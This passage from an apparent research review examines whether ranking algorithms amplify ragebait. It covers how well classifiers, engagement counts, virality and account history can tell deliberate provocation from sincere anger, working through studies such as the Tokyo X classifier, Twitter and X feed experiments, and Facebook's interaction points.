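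Budak and colleagues also warn against being impressed by large view counts. The 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views together, but that was only 0.04% of everything Americans viewed on the platform that quarter. Budak and colleagues think algorithms on average push people towards more moderate content, and offer extreme content mainly to those who have sought it out. If so, demoting extreme content would change little for most users, and the rest could look for it elsewhere.

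This argument is less convincing for ragebait. Many of the studies behind it counted visits to known extremist channels or untrustworthy websites, and the one-cent video would appear in neither category. Such posts aren't especially rare. Qi and colleagues' figure for ragebait was 4%, and AAPA made up a tenth of participants' feeds in Piccardi and colleagues' study. Most of the tipper's viewers saw his video because X or TikTok recommended it, not because they looked for him.

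Concentrated exposure can also be a reason to act. Budak and colleagues want to hold platforms accountable for the small groups who see the most false and extreme content, because the risk of real-world harm is greatest there. An average across 23,000 people could easily hide a change in a few hundred of them. Nyhan and colleagues looked for effects in many subgroups and found none, but they divided people by traits such as ideology and digital literacy, not by how much uncivil content they saw.

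### What would count against this view

The sceptics' best experiments changed the order of the whole feed or the mix of sources in it. A more direct test would demote only hostile posts. If hostility comes almost entirely from outside the feed, this should improve feelings towards the other party no more than the chronological feed did. A reliable improvement would be evidence against the sceptics, particularly on X, where turning the entire algorithm on or off had no such effect.

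Two experiments that changed specific kinds of content improved scores on the feeling thermometer by about two points (Piccardi and colleagues) and one and a half points (Stray and colleagues). These results suggest that ranking makes some difference, but it could still be a minor cause. An improvement of that size would only narrow a 60-point gap to about 58. To show that ranking is the main cause, researchers would need to find much larger effects or show that small ones add up over years.

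## Can a classifier tell deliberate provocation from sincere anger?

Classifier labels match readers' judgments of which posts look like ragebait moderately well. There is much less evidence that classifiers can identify why someone wrote a post, because researchers rarely ask the author. In the most direct attempt to detect ragebait, a University of Tokyo study by Qi and colleagues, the classifier reached 84% accuracy, though that figure is easy to misread.

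### How the Tokyo classifier learned

Qi and colleagues began with a 1% sample of Japanese-language activity on X from October 2022 to June 2023. They kept posts of at least 20 characters that had more than 50 likes, reposts, replies or quotes, and dropped advertising, which left about 5.8 million posts. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller language models, labelled 20,000 of these, chosen at random, and classed 822 (4.11%) as ragebait.

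Since 822 examples are too few to train a good classifier, the team used them to train a rough one, which was right 74% of the time on a balanced test. They then used it to search the remaining posts for likely ragebait. GPT-5.4 mini labelled 30,000 popular candidates and classed 8,747 of them as ragebait. After removing duplicates, the team had 9,279 ragebait posts. They added the same number of other posts and set aside 2,000 of the resulting 18,558 for testing.

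They trained six Japanese language models on the rest and let the best three vote on each post. The majority vote matched GPT's label on 84.05% of the test posts, with a precision of 82.65% and a recall of 86.20%.

The 84% is therefore agreement with GPT-5.4 mini. To check GPT's labels, two crowdworkers judged 200 of the posts without seeing them. One agreed with GPT on 75% of the posts and the other on 74.5%, while the two agreed with each other on 78.5%. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time on such a sample, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

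kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

After correcting for 50% chance agreement, the two humans' agreement is (0.785 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.57, and GPT's agreement with either human is about 0.50. GPT therefore matched a human rater nearly as well as a second human did. But the classifier's disagreements with GPT can add to GPT's disagreements with a human rater. If the two sets of disagreements were unrelated, the classifier would agree with that rater on only about 67% of a balanced set.

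The crowdworkers judged whether a post appeared to be written to provoke, but nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they intended. Qi and colleagues print three posts that GPT and both raters labeled ragebait, including the remark about people who are neither right-wing nor left-wing. In the second, the author claims to have stopped being angry at people who believe the government and decided they are fools for life. In the third, the author complains that there are almost no decent people in the world. All three would annoy many readers, but the second could come from someone who sincerely despises the government's supporters, and the third from someone going through a terrible week.

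Some complaints are labelled as ordinary posts rather than bait, though. One printed example is about a cooker that cost nearly 50,000 yen and that its owner used only in the first year.

The team then ran the classifier on 17.4 million posts, and it flagged 6.42% of them. Four topics made up 52% of the content of flagged posts and 15% of the content of other posts. These were party politics, moral condemnation and personal conflict, vaccines and infectious diseases, and gender and discrimination. Flagged posts continued to get more replies and quote posts than others for several days, after adjusting for the author's follower count, and gained reposts slightly faster. In a separate set of posts, 52% of replies to flagged posts were negative, compared with 21% of replies to others. For quote posts, the figures were 63% and 23%.

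The patterns that Qi and colleagues take as evidence of intentionally provocative content would look much the same if the classifier had found sincere opinions on divisive subjects. Someone who honestly believes that a vaccine made them ill also writes about vaccines and gets angry replies. Nearly half the replies to flagged posts were positive, which suggests that many of the posters had a sympathetic audience.

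### From a balanced test to a real feed

GPT labeled half of the 2,000 test posts as ragebait. The classifier caught 862 of those 1,000 and wrongly flagged 181 of the other 1,000, a false-positive rate of about 18%. If it made errors at the same rates in a feed where 4.11% of posts are ragebait, it would correctly flag 354 of every 10,000 posts and wrongly flag 1,736. Its precision would be 17%, so if a platform demoted every flagged post, about five out of six demoted posts would not be ragebait.

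With those error rates, however, the classifier would have flagged about 21% of all posts, but it actually flagged 6.42%. If the 4.11% base rate and the 86% recall still hold, about 55% of the flagged posts would be ragebait (the precision), and the false-positive rate would be only 3%.

The gap between 18% and 3% probably comes from how the team built the test set. About 53% of the pool that supplied its innocent posts were near misses (called "hard negatives" in machine learning), which the rough detector had picked out as likely ragebait and GPT had then rejected. A random feed contains far more greetings, drawings and holiday photos, which are easy to classify correctly. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of random innocent posts, it must wrongly flag about 32% of the near misses to reach 18% overall. The waitress's furious complaint is much closer to a near miss than to a holiday photo,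 so the classifier is more likely to wrongly flag it than a typical innocent post.

The estimate of 55% may also be too high. More than 90% of the ragebait in the dataset came from the rough detector's search, so the test contains little ragebait of the kinds the detector missed. Recall in a real feed could easily be lower than 86%. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical recall of 60%.

| Assumptions, for 10,000 posts of which 411 are ragebait | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
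|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the balanced test | 2,090 | 354 | 17% |
| 6.42% flagged, recall of 86% | 642 | 354 | 55% |
| 6.42% flagged, recall of 60% | 642 | 247 | 38% |

Another of the study's results confirms that the base rate and the recall can't both carry over everywhere. Among 34.5 million posts with at least one reply or quote, the classifier flagged only 2.45%. That is 245 posts in 10,000, fewer than the 354 ragebait posts it would have caught if both rates had carried over. Ragebait may be rarer in the two large collections because, unlike the original sample, they weren't restricted to posts with more than 50 reactions. A lower base rate would reduce the precision further.

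To settle the question, people would have to label a random sample of posts from a real feed. Precision is easier to measure, since raters could judge 1,000 flagged posts and count the mistakes. Recall takes more labeling because the missed ragebait is scattered among the unflagged posts. With a recall of 86%, only about 57 of the 9,358 unflagged posts would be ragebait, and raters would have to read about 8,000 posts to find 50 of them.

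### What authors feel and what readers see

Even that sample would measure readers' impressions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well such impressions match the author's own account. They asked 123 American social media users to submit 729 of their own posts and to choose the emotions in each from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result:

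F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The language models averaged 0.40. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the author averaged 0.32, and other strangers 0.28.

Choosing among 28 options is harder than answering yes or no about ragebait, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But the people who wrote these posts had no reason to hide anything, while the tipper has one, because his videos earn more if viewers believe he means it. The models also agreed with one another more than the human raters did, yet were still often wrong about the author. High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they have understood why someone wrote a post.

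Readers also tend to overestimate anger. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes research in which a team led by the psychologist William Brady contacted people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Another 650 people then judged the tweets and, on the whole, saw more outrage than the tweeters had reported. They judged happiness more accurately. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reproduced the effects after correcting an error that had duplicated some of the data.

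Brady's result has two possible explanations. Readers may mistake mild annoyance for fury, or posters may write more angrily than they feel because outrage gets attention. Only the second resembles ragebait, and a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish between them.

An author can also be sincere and provocative at once. Roytburg (2026), in *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains*, interviewed Robby Lefkowitz, who has typically earned between $3,000 and $10,000 a month from his posts on X. Lefkowitz said that he stands by about 80% of them and writes the other 20% to "get the people going". By his account, a classifier that flagged all his posts as insincere would be wrong about 80% of them. But he may well have worded some of those sincere posts to make people angry too, and they would still be ragebait. A platform would therefore need to know whether the author wanted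 readers to be angry, and whether that was for the sake of attention, as well as whether the author believed the post. The waitress would say that she wanted readers to be angry, and perhaps that she did it for attention.

### Irony and missing context

A recent competition shows how much these judgments vary between languages. For *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 110,000 texts in 22 languages to study polarization, meaning hostile division between groups. The task was part of SemEval, an annual series of contests in which research teams build systems to analyse the same texts, and 67 teams took part. Their systems had to decide whether a text was polarized, which kind of division it concerned (such as political or religious), and which rhetorical methods its author used, such as vilification or stereotyping.

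| Language | Agreement between human raters (kappa) | Best F1: polarized or not | Best F1: kind of division | Best F1: rhetorical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Khmer | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Scores on the yes-or-no question are about as good as the Tokyo classifier's. In most of these languages, they fall sharply when the system must identify how the author tries to influence the reader, which is closer to what a ragebait classifier needs to do. Disagreement among raters explains only part of the difficulty. Khmer raters agreed with each other far more than English raters did, yet the best Khmer system was worse at spotting polarization than the best English one. Naseem and colleagues suspect that the models lack knowledge of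 local politics and culture.

Human raters needed such knowledge too, especially for sarcasm. In German, their agreement was only 0.10 on a similar scale. *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a paper from one of the entrants, adds that polarization mostly works through framing, rhetoric and cultural references rather than open hate speech. For example, "One cent is plenty, they live on smiles" is bait if the tipper writes it and a bitter joke if a waiter does. Readers who know the author would understand which was meant, but a classifier that receives only the sentence lacks the information to tell.

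Asking a second model doesn't supply the missing context. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested how models that read text and images apply Bluesky's moderation rules. Each model kept 95 to 96% of its decisions when the researchers made the instructions more or less detailed, and different models usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, they also cited different rules, and for one pair the correlation between the rules cited fell from 0.87 to 0.48. A user who asked why the platform had demoted a borderline post might therefore get a different reason from each model.

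Smaller and older models were far less consistent. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned four models various personality types and had them label hate speech. On one dataset, one model's rate of disagreement with the human labels was often 70% or more, while another's was typically 30 to 50%. The assigned personality also changed the results. Switching models can therefore change whose posts a platform demotes, even if its policy stays the same.

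The Tokyo classifier and those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge read only text, so they also miss any context in images. A model that processes images could detect the $200 bill and the single coin, which would show what happened in the restaurant but not whether the man was mean, joking or working. More than half of the posts in Li and colleagues' study contained images, and the language models were given full screenshots, but they still couldn't reliably identify the posters' emotions.

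### Whose anger gets flagged

A classifier's mistakes do more harm when they repeatedly affect the same people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the older evidence on dialect. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human raters were less likely to label these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in, so part of the bias came from the labels. In a later study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

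Newer tests still find such biases. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Such errors can silence people who did nothing wrong. Prompted language models also make uneven errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested them on sentences that differed only in the target group. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, which leaves women less protected.

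*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the insulted group use among themselves. The models gave almost the same explanation each time the researchers repeated a question. But when a model mentioned the community unprompted, it used the formal language of an outsider. Reclaimed slurs pose a similar problem to ragebait, because the words alone don't determine whether the author means to hurt anyone.

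Systems in the polarization contest also performed much better in some languages than in others. They correctly identified about 24% of the texts about gender or sexuality in Amharic and 83% in Chinese. For texts about religion, they correctly identified 37% in Telugu and 91% in Hindi.

When ragebait is scarce, a modest difference in error rates can greatly change the share of flags that are correct. If the Tokyo classifier wrongly flagged 3% of innocent posts in standard Japanese but 6% in some dialect, with the same base rate and recall for both, 55% of its flags would be correct in standard Japanese and 38% in the dialect. Qi and colleagues don't report errors for different groups of authors, so the real gap could be larger than this or zero. There is some reason to worry, since gender and discrimination was among the topics most typical of flagged posts, and people who suffer discrimination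 have the most reason to write about it.

### Clues outside the post

A platform can also look at an account's other activity. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 accounts that a security institute had identified as foreign trolls on Naver, South Korea's main news portal. The researchers used 24 features of each account, including how often it repeated its own comments and whether it followed known trolls. Their best model distinguished the trolls from 81 ordinary accounts with an F1 of 0.94.

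Human raters in the same study judged records of behaviour much more consistently than feelings. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a comment came from abroad (0.994), because they could see the region it was written in, but only moderately on whether it expressed a moral emotion such as contempt (0.512).

But this test was easier than real life. The researchers picked 100 ordinary accounts, read 20 comments from each, and kept only the 81 that all three considered clearly innocent. That left out doubtful accounts, whereas the Tokyo test included many doubtful posts. When Kim and colleagues applied the model to about 4 million accounts, it flagged 23,998 (0.59%) as suspected trolls. If the model wrongly flags one innocent account in 200, about 20,000 of those are mistakes, and a test with 81 innocent accounts could easily miss an error rate that low. The flagged accounts commented at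 times more similar to those of known trolls than other users did, which suggests that the model found something real, but the researchers haven't verified the accounts individually.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) tests a method for detecting bots by how much an account's habits vary. The method converts the account's posts, reposts, replies and pauses into a string of letters, splits the string into sessions, and measures how much each session differs from the last. Genuine users tend to vary moderately. Some bots hardly vary, while others change abruptly, perhaps because their owners have put them to a new use. Across 32 influence campaigns on Twitter, the method had an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.53 to 0.76 for three older methods that look for shared hashtags, shared reposts or synchronised activity. On a network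 of bots that used ChatGPT, two of the older methods did better, at 0.99 against 0.94.

These tests used equal numbers of suspicious and ordinary accounts, so the base-rate problem applies here too. The method also records whether a post contains text, a link or an image, but not what the post means, so the tipper who uploads a video every evening might look much like a bakery that uploads a photo every morning.

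Contradictions would be better evidence of insincerity. If an account insults waiters one day and complains about its own tips as a waiter the next, at least one of the posts is probably insincere, since people rarely change both their job and their opinions within a day. A language model could compare an account's posts to find such reversals, which neither system does. A platform would still have to allow for people who change their minds or share an account.

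Coordination can also be strong evidence. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a group of accounts that posted identical content supporting one candidate within five minutes of each other, which is hard to explain innocently. But Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues point out in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) that coordination, false identity and harm are separate things. Activists coordinate under their own names, fans of a singer coordinate for fun, and one person with a fake account can cause trouble alone. Researchers have become good at finding coordination but have had little success telling harmful coordination from harmless coordination. If the waitress's colleagues all repost her complaint after their shift, a detector may well flag them for coordinating, even though they are doing no harm.

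False identity is a poor guide to provocation. In November 2025, X began to show where each account seems to operate from. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) reported that some prominent accounts posing as American Trump supporters seemed to be run from other countries. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Michigan Public (2025) that money largely motivated such accounts, since rage is an easy way to generate clicks.

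In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) compared 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's data placed half of them elsewhere. Before X introduced location transparency, these accounts had posted more scams and misleading content than the others but less toxic content, and they favoured neither party. Some of their owners may have moved abroad. A toxicity score would miss politely worded ragebait, so the study doesn't rule out that some of these accounts were baiting Americans for money. But a platform that treated a false location as proof of ragebait would mostly flag accounts that weren't posting it.

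Payment gives everyone in a payment programme a motive to provoke, but sometimes other facts show who is acting on it. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) describes "meme factories" in countries such as Indonesia, India and China that post on pages supporting One Nation, an Australian party, without really knowing who its founder Pauline Hanson is. They can hardly be sincere supporters. By contrast, if the waitress joined a payment programme after her complaint went viral, the complaint would be no less true.

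Provocation also doesn't always make money. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) studied 16,349 videos from 20 controversial YouTube channels. Toxic comments were associated with higher engagement but less monetisation, which was measured from signs such as sales links in the video descriptions. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) cites psychological research from 2014 which found that some people enjoy making others angry, and a classifier that relied on payment would miss those who do it unpaid.

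An account's record could change the estimate a classifier makes from a post's text. Suppose provocateurs are five times as likely as sincere authors to have a record of frequent contradictions. If the text alone gives a post a 55% chance of being ragebait, its odds are 55 to 45. The record multiplies those odds by five, which raises the chance to 86%. If the text gives only a 17% chance, the same record raises it to 51%, or about even. The platform can't keep multiplying the odds for every new clue, because the clues overlap. For instance, an account that copies other people's posts is also more likely to be posting for money.

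X already excludes accounts from its payment programme for repeatedly soliciting engagement. Сизов (2026), in *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент* ("X cracks down on creators who steal content"), explains that three offences are enough, such as three promises to follow everyone who replies, and that X also refers the account for possible suspension. An account's record helps much less with a single viral post from someone who has rarely posted before, such as the waitress's first complaint.

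## Does engagement or virality reveal harm?

When someone who rarely posts goes viral, the platform has little account history to check, but it can still count reactions without reading the post. A high count shows that the post moved many people to act but gives very little indication of why, so demoting whatever spreads is not a reliable way to target harmful posts. The type of engagement is more informative, and replies seem to fit people's own values least.

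### Why large counts mislead

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that in autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his own company's posts, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. A harmless post, such as a cake recipe, can get just as many shares, and the count alone doesn't show whether people shared a post because they loved it or because they couldn't believe anyone wrote it.

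Most viral posts are harmless because most posts are harmless. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 posts, of which 4,000 are ragebait, and 1% of the other 96,000 go viral. The table shows what happens as ragebait becomes more likely to go viral. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that a ragebait post goes viral | Viral ragebait | Other viral posts | Share of viral posts that are ragebait |
|---|---|---|---|
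| 1% | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| 3% | 120 | 960 | 11% |
| 10% | 400 | 960 | 29% |
| 24% | 960 | 960 | 50% |

If 4,000 of 100,000 posts are ragebait, and 3% of ragebait goes viral compared with 1% of other posts, a platform that demotes every viral post will demote 120 ragebait posts and 960 others. Eight of every nine demoted posts won't be ragebait, and the platform will miss the 3,880 ragebait posts that didn't go viral.

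Luck also plays a large part in what spreads. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to do well early got more attention, which increased their lead. A song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups, and its quality was a poor predictor of its success. The one-cent video could likewise fail one day and reach a million people on another, even if its content stayed the same.

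By the time a post's view count is high, many people have already seen it. A Facebook data scientist wrote in April 2019 that harmful content can go viral "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects", as Hagey and Horwitz report. If a platform reviews posts at 100,000 views, and a post would otherwise reach 250,000, 40% of the exposure has already happened. Reviewing at 10,000 views would prevent nearly all of it, but the platform would have to review far more posts. Even a late review can often prevent some exposure. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* reports that false rumours on Twitter kept spreading for about 150 hours on average and true ones for 72, although most of the sharing may have happened in the first few hours. A platform could also act on predicted spread, but before anyone has reacted, it would have to base the prediction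 on the post and its author, so it would still need a classifier.

People can also fake a count or inflate it by posting all day. In the five months before the 2016 US election, fake and extremely biased news made up 25% of the tweets that linked to news outlets. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* puts the share at 12% after adjusting for how active users were. Automated accounts that spread fake news were also much more active than those that spread other news. If platforms demoted posts for going viral, people could fake virality to suppress posts they disliked. The owner of the restaurant that kept the waitress's tips could buy 5,000 reposts of her complaint to get it demoted.

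### True and false news

The idea that spread reveals harm comes in large part from a famous 2018 study, *The spread of true and false news online*, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. It examined about 126,000 cascades on Twitter, each consisting of an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that followed. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories, which about three million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017.

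False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False cascades were deeper (more retweets in a row) and broader (more people retweeting at the same step). Neither popular accounts nor bots explained the difference, since the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and bots sped up true and false stories equally.

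If falsehoods spread in cascades of a distinctive depth and breadth, a platform could detect them without judging what they said. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* claims to offer such a method. However, cascade shape depends heavily on size, since a cascade of 10,000 retweets has far more room to be deep than a cascade of 100. When Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared false and true cascades of the same size in the 2018 data, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Matching on size doesn't remove every difference between kinds of content, as videos, pictures, news and petitions still spread in different shapes.

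Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by much the same mechanism, and that false news is simply more infectious. The shape of a cascade therefore tells us almost nothing beyond what its size does, and size has the base-rate problem. Outsiders usually can't see the shape anyway. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that X, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads typically attribute every reshare to the original poster, so researchers have to guess who passed a post to whom. Their guesses get worse as cascades grow.

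Falsehood is also a different problem from ragebait. The one-cent video makes no checkable factual claim, and the waitress's complaint is true. Vosoughi and his colleagues found that false stories drew more surprise and disgust in replies, but they don't report a difference in anger.

### What Twitter's algorithm picked out

Engagement seems to go with hostility. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of nearly three million posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress, in which posts about the opposing political side were shared about twice as often as posts about one's own. But share counts can't separate what the algorithm does from what users choose. People may follow angry accounts because they enjoy them, in which case an algorithm that shows them anger is giving them what they want.

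Smitha Milli and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of their 806 American participants, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side and whether it changed how they felt about each side.

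| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility towards the other side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The tweets the algorithm selected made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. GPT-4's labels for the same tweets gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on readers being easily offended.

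People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets slightly less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable guide to people's taste in general, but in politics the algorithm selected angrier tweets that people valued a little less. This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm merely gives people the anger they deliberately seek, though it doesn't show that the people who wrote the tweets were trying to provoke anyone.

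Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent", −1 for "no") and kept the top ten. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also did not measurably improve readers' feelings about either side. Ranking posts this way could reduce the anger people see while strengthening their echo chambers.

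The pool of 20 tweets may exaggerate that risk, since the engagement-based algorithm had selected about half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side if the pool contained any. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study captured only single moments in early 2023, so it can't show how years of such a feed affect readers or how much the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed.

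### Replies and values on X

If engagement and approval differ, it would help to know which kind of engagement is responsible. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied this question in the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The users stated how much they cared about each of Schwartz's 19 basic values, and a language model scored how strongly each post expressed them. To find which values the algorithm amplified, the researchers compared posts from followed accounts that reached the algorithmic feed with those that didn't.

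They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the values a person ranks highest are also the ones the posts express most, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The posts that the algorithm amplified matched at −0.15, so it had a weak tendency to amplify values its users cared less about.

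| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values well. Replies matched them worst, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. This is the only result in the study's table that supports the summary in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, which says that users engage more with content they disagree with. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein and colleagues suggest that they matter because X gives predicted replies so much more weight than likes. On this account, when a Democrat argues with a post, the algorithm registers the reply and shows them more posts like it.

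That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had 961 labelled interactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies come from about 65 interactions, divided between the parties. Nobody varied the weight on replies to see whether the feed changed. It's also possible that X has more right-wing content, so that Republicans' replies are more often to posts they like. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why the parties differed. In a second round of data collection, the match was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the gap between the parties seems better supported than the claim that the algorithm works against everyone.

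The study also measured values, not anger. The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring and dependability. A photo of a church wedding could count as misaligned for someone who cares little about tradition without making them angry. Headlines about ragebait therefore went beyond the data, even though Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to them by blaming angry replies.

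Posts with high total engagement across the platform matched individual users' values less closely than the posts those users had liked or reposted, and they matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Total engagement partly reflects who is most active on the platform. However, when Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people rank their feeds by their own values, the resulting order did not correlate with X's, so a platform can't find everyone's preferred order just by reversing X's.

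### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook had already tried rewarding comments across its feed. After people commented and shared less in 2017, it reorganised the feed in early 2018 around a measure called "meaningful social interactions". It asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and ran experiments on what encouraged people to post. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal documents that list the points used in the measure for the first half of 2018.

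| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Text counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so "You should be ashamed of yourself" earned 30 points, while "Thank you so much" was too short to qualify. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.3 if the two people were strangers, which still left the insult with nine points.

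The people surveyed cared more about whom they interacted with than about how. A friend's comment on a holiday photo is probably meaningful, but it was a mistake to assume the same of a comment under a list about white people. By November 2018, a Facebook researcher had found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

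Facebook could identify one kind of anger through its angry reaction button. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Later cuts reduced the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then to zero. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that accounts of these changes make it sound as if Facebook had set out to promote anger, when it had given "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" the same five points. The choice of zero wasn't purely scientific, since staff had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

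Giving the angry face zero weight affects the waitress and tipper posts alike, because readers would click it under both. It also has no effect on angry comments. The same revision filtered out deleted and single-character comments, but Metz mentions no filter for insults.

Engagement scores could also be too high for Facebook's demotions to work. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as bad, which usually moved the post well down the feed. But Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, which was enough to rank first even when halved.

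### Richer signals

A platform can combine several counts. Ragebait on Japanese X gained replies faster than other posts but gained likes at almost the same pace, so the number of replies per like helps somewhat to identify it. X has written a similar rule for reposts per like but hasn't switched it on. However, questions also get many replies and few likes. If "What should I cook tonight?" and the one-cent video each have 2,000 replies and 500 likes, both have a ratio of 4. The tipper can also buy 1,500 likes to lower his ratio to 1, which the person asking about dinner has no reason to do.

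The emotion in the replies would separate those two posts easily. It works less well when the person posting is someone others already hate. If two men post a wedding photo and strangers fill the replies with abuse, the photo will look like ragebait to any system that measures anger in replies, and demoting it would give the strangers what they wanted. Emotional signals also mean different things in different countries. Metz reports that people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, while Facebook's formula still gave it the same points as "love".

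Hides and reports express disapproval more directly, but as Milli and colleagues note, platforms record far fewer of them than likes or replies, so they are harder for the platforms' models to predict. A hide can also mean that the viewer is bored or has already seen the post. Organised groups can abuse reports, and the restaurant owner could ask ten friends to report the waitress.

Surveys come closest to measuring harm directly. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that survey answers typically correlate with the platforms' own measures of harmful content. But a platform can ask users about only a tiny fraction of posts, and asking about the feed as a whole doesn't solve this because people misjudge it. Epstein and colleagues' participants, for example, thought X's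 algorithm matched their values better than it did.

People's answers also depend on which preference a question brings out. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt their time had been less well spent. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found a similar conflict among 20 Americans in their late teens and early twenties, who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The researchers deliberately left out people without this conflict, so the study can't show how common it is.

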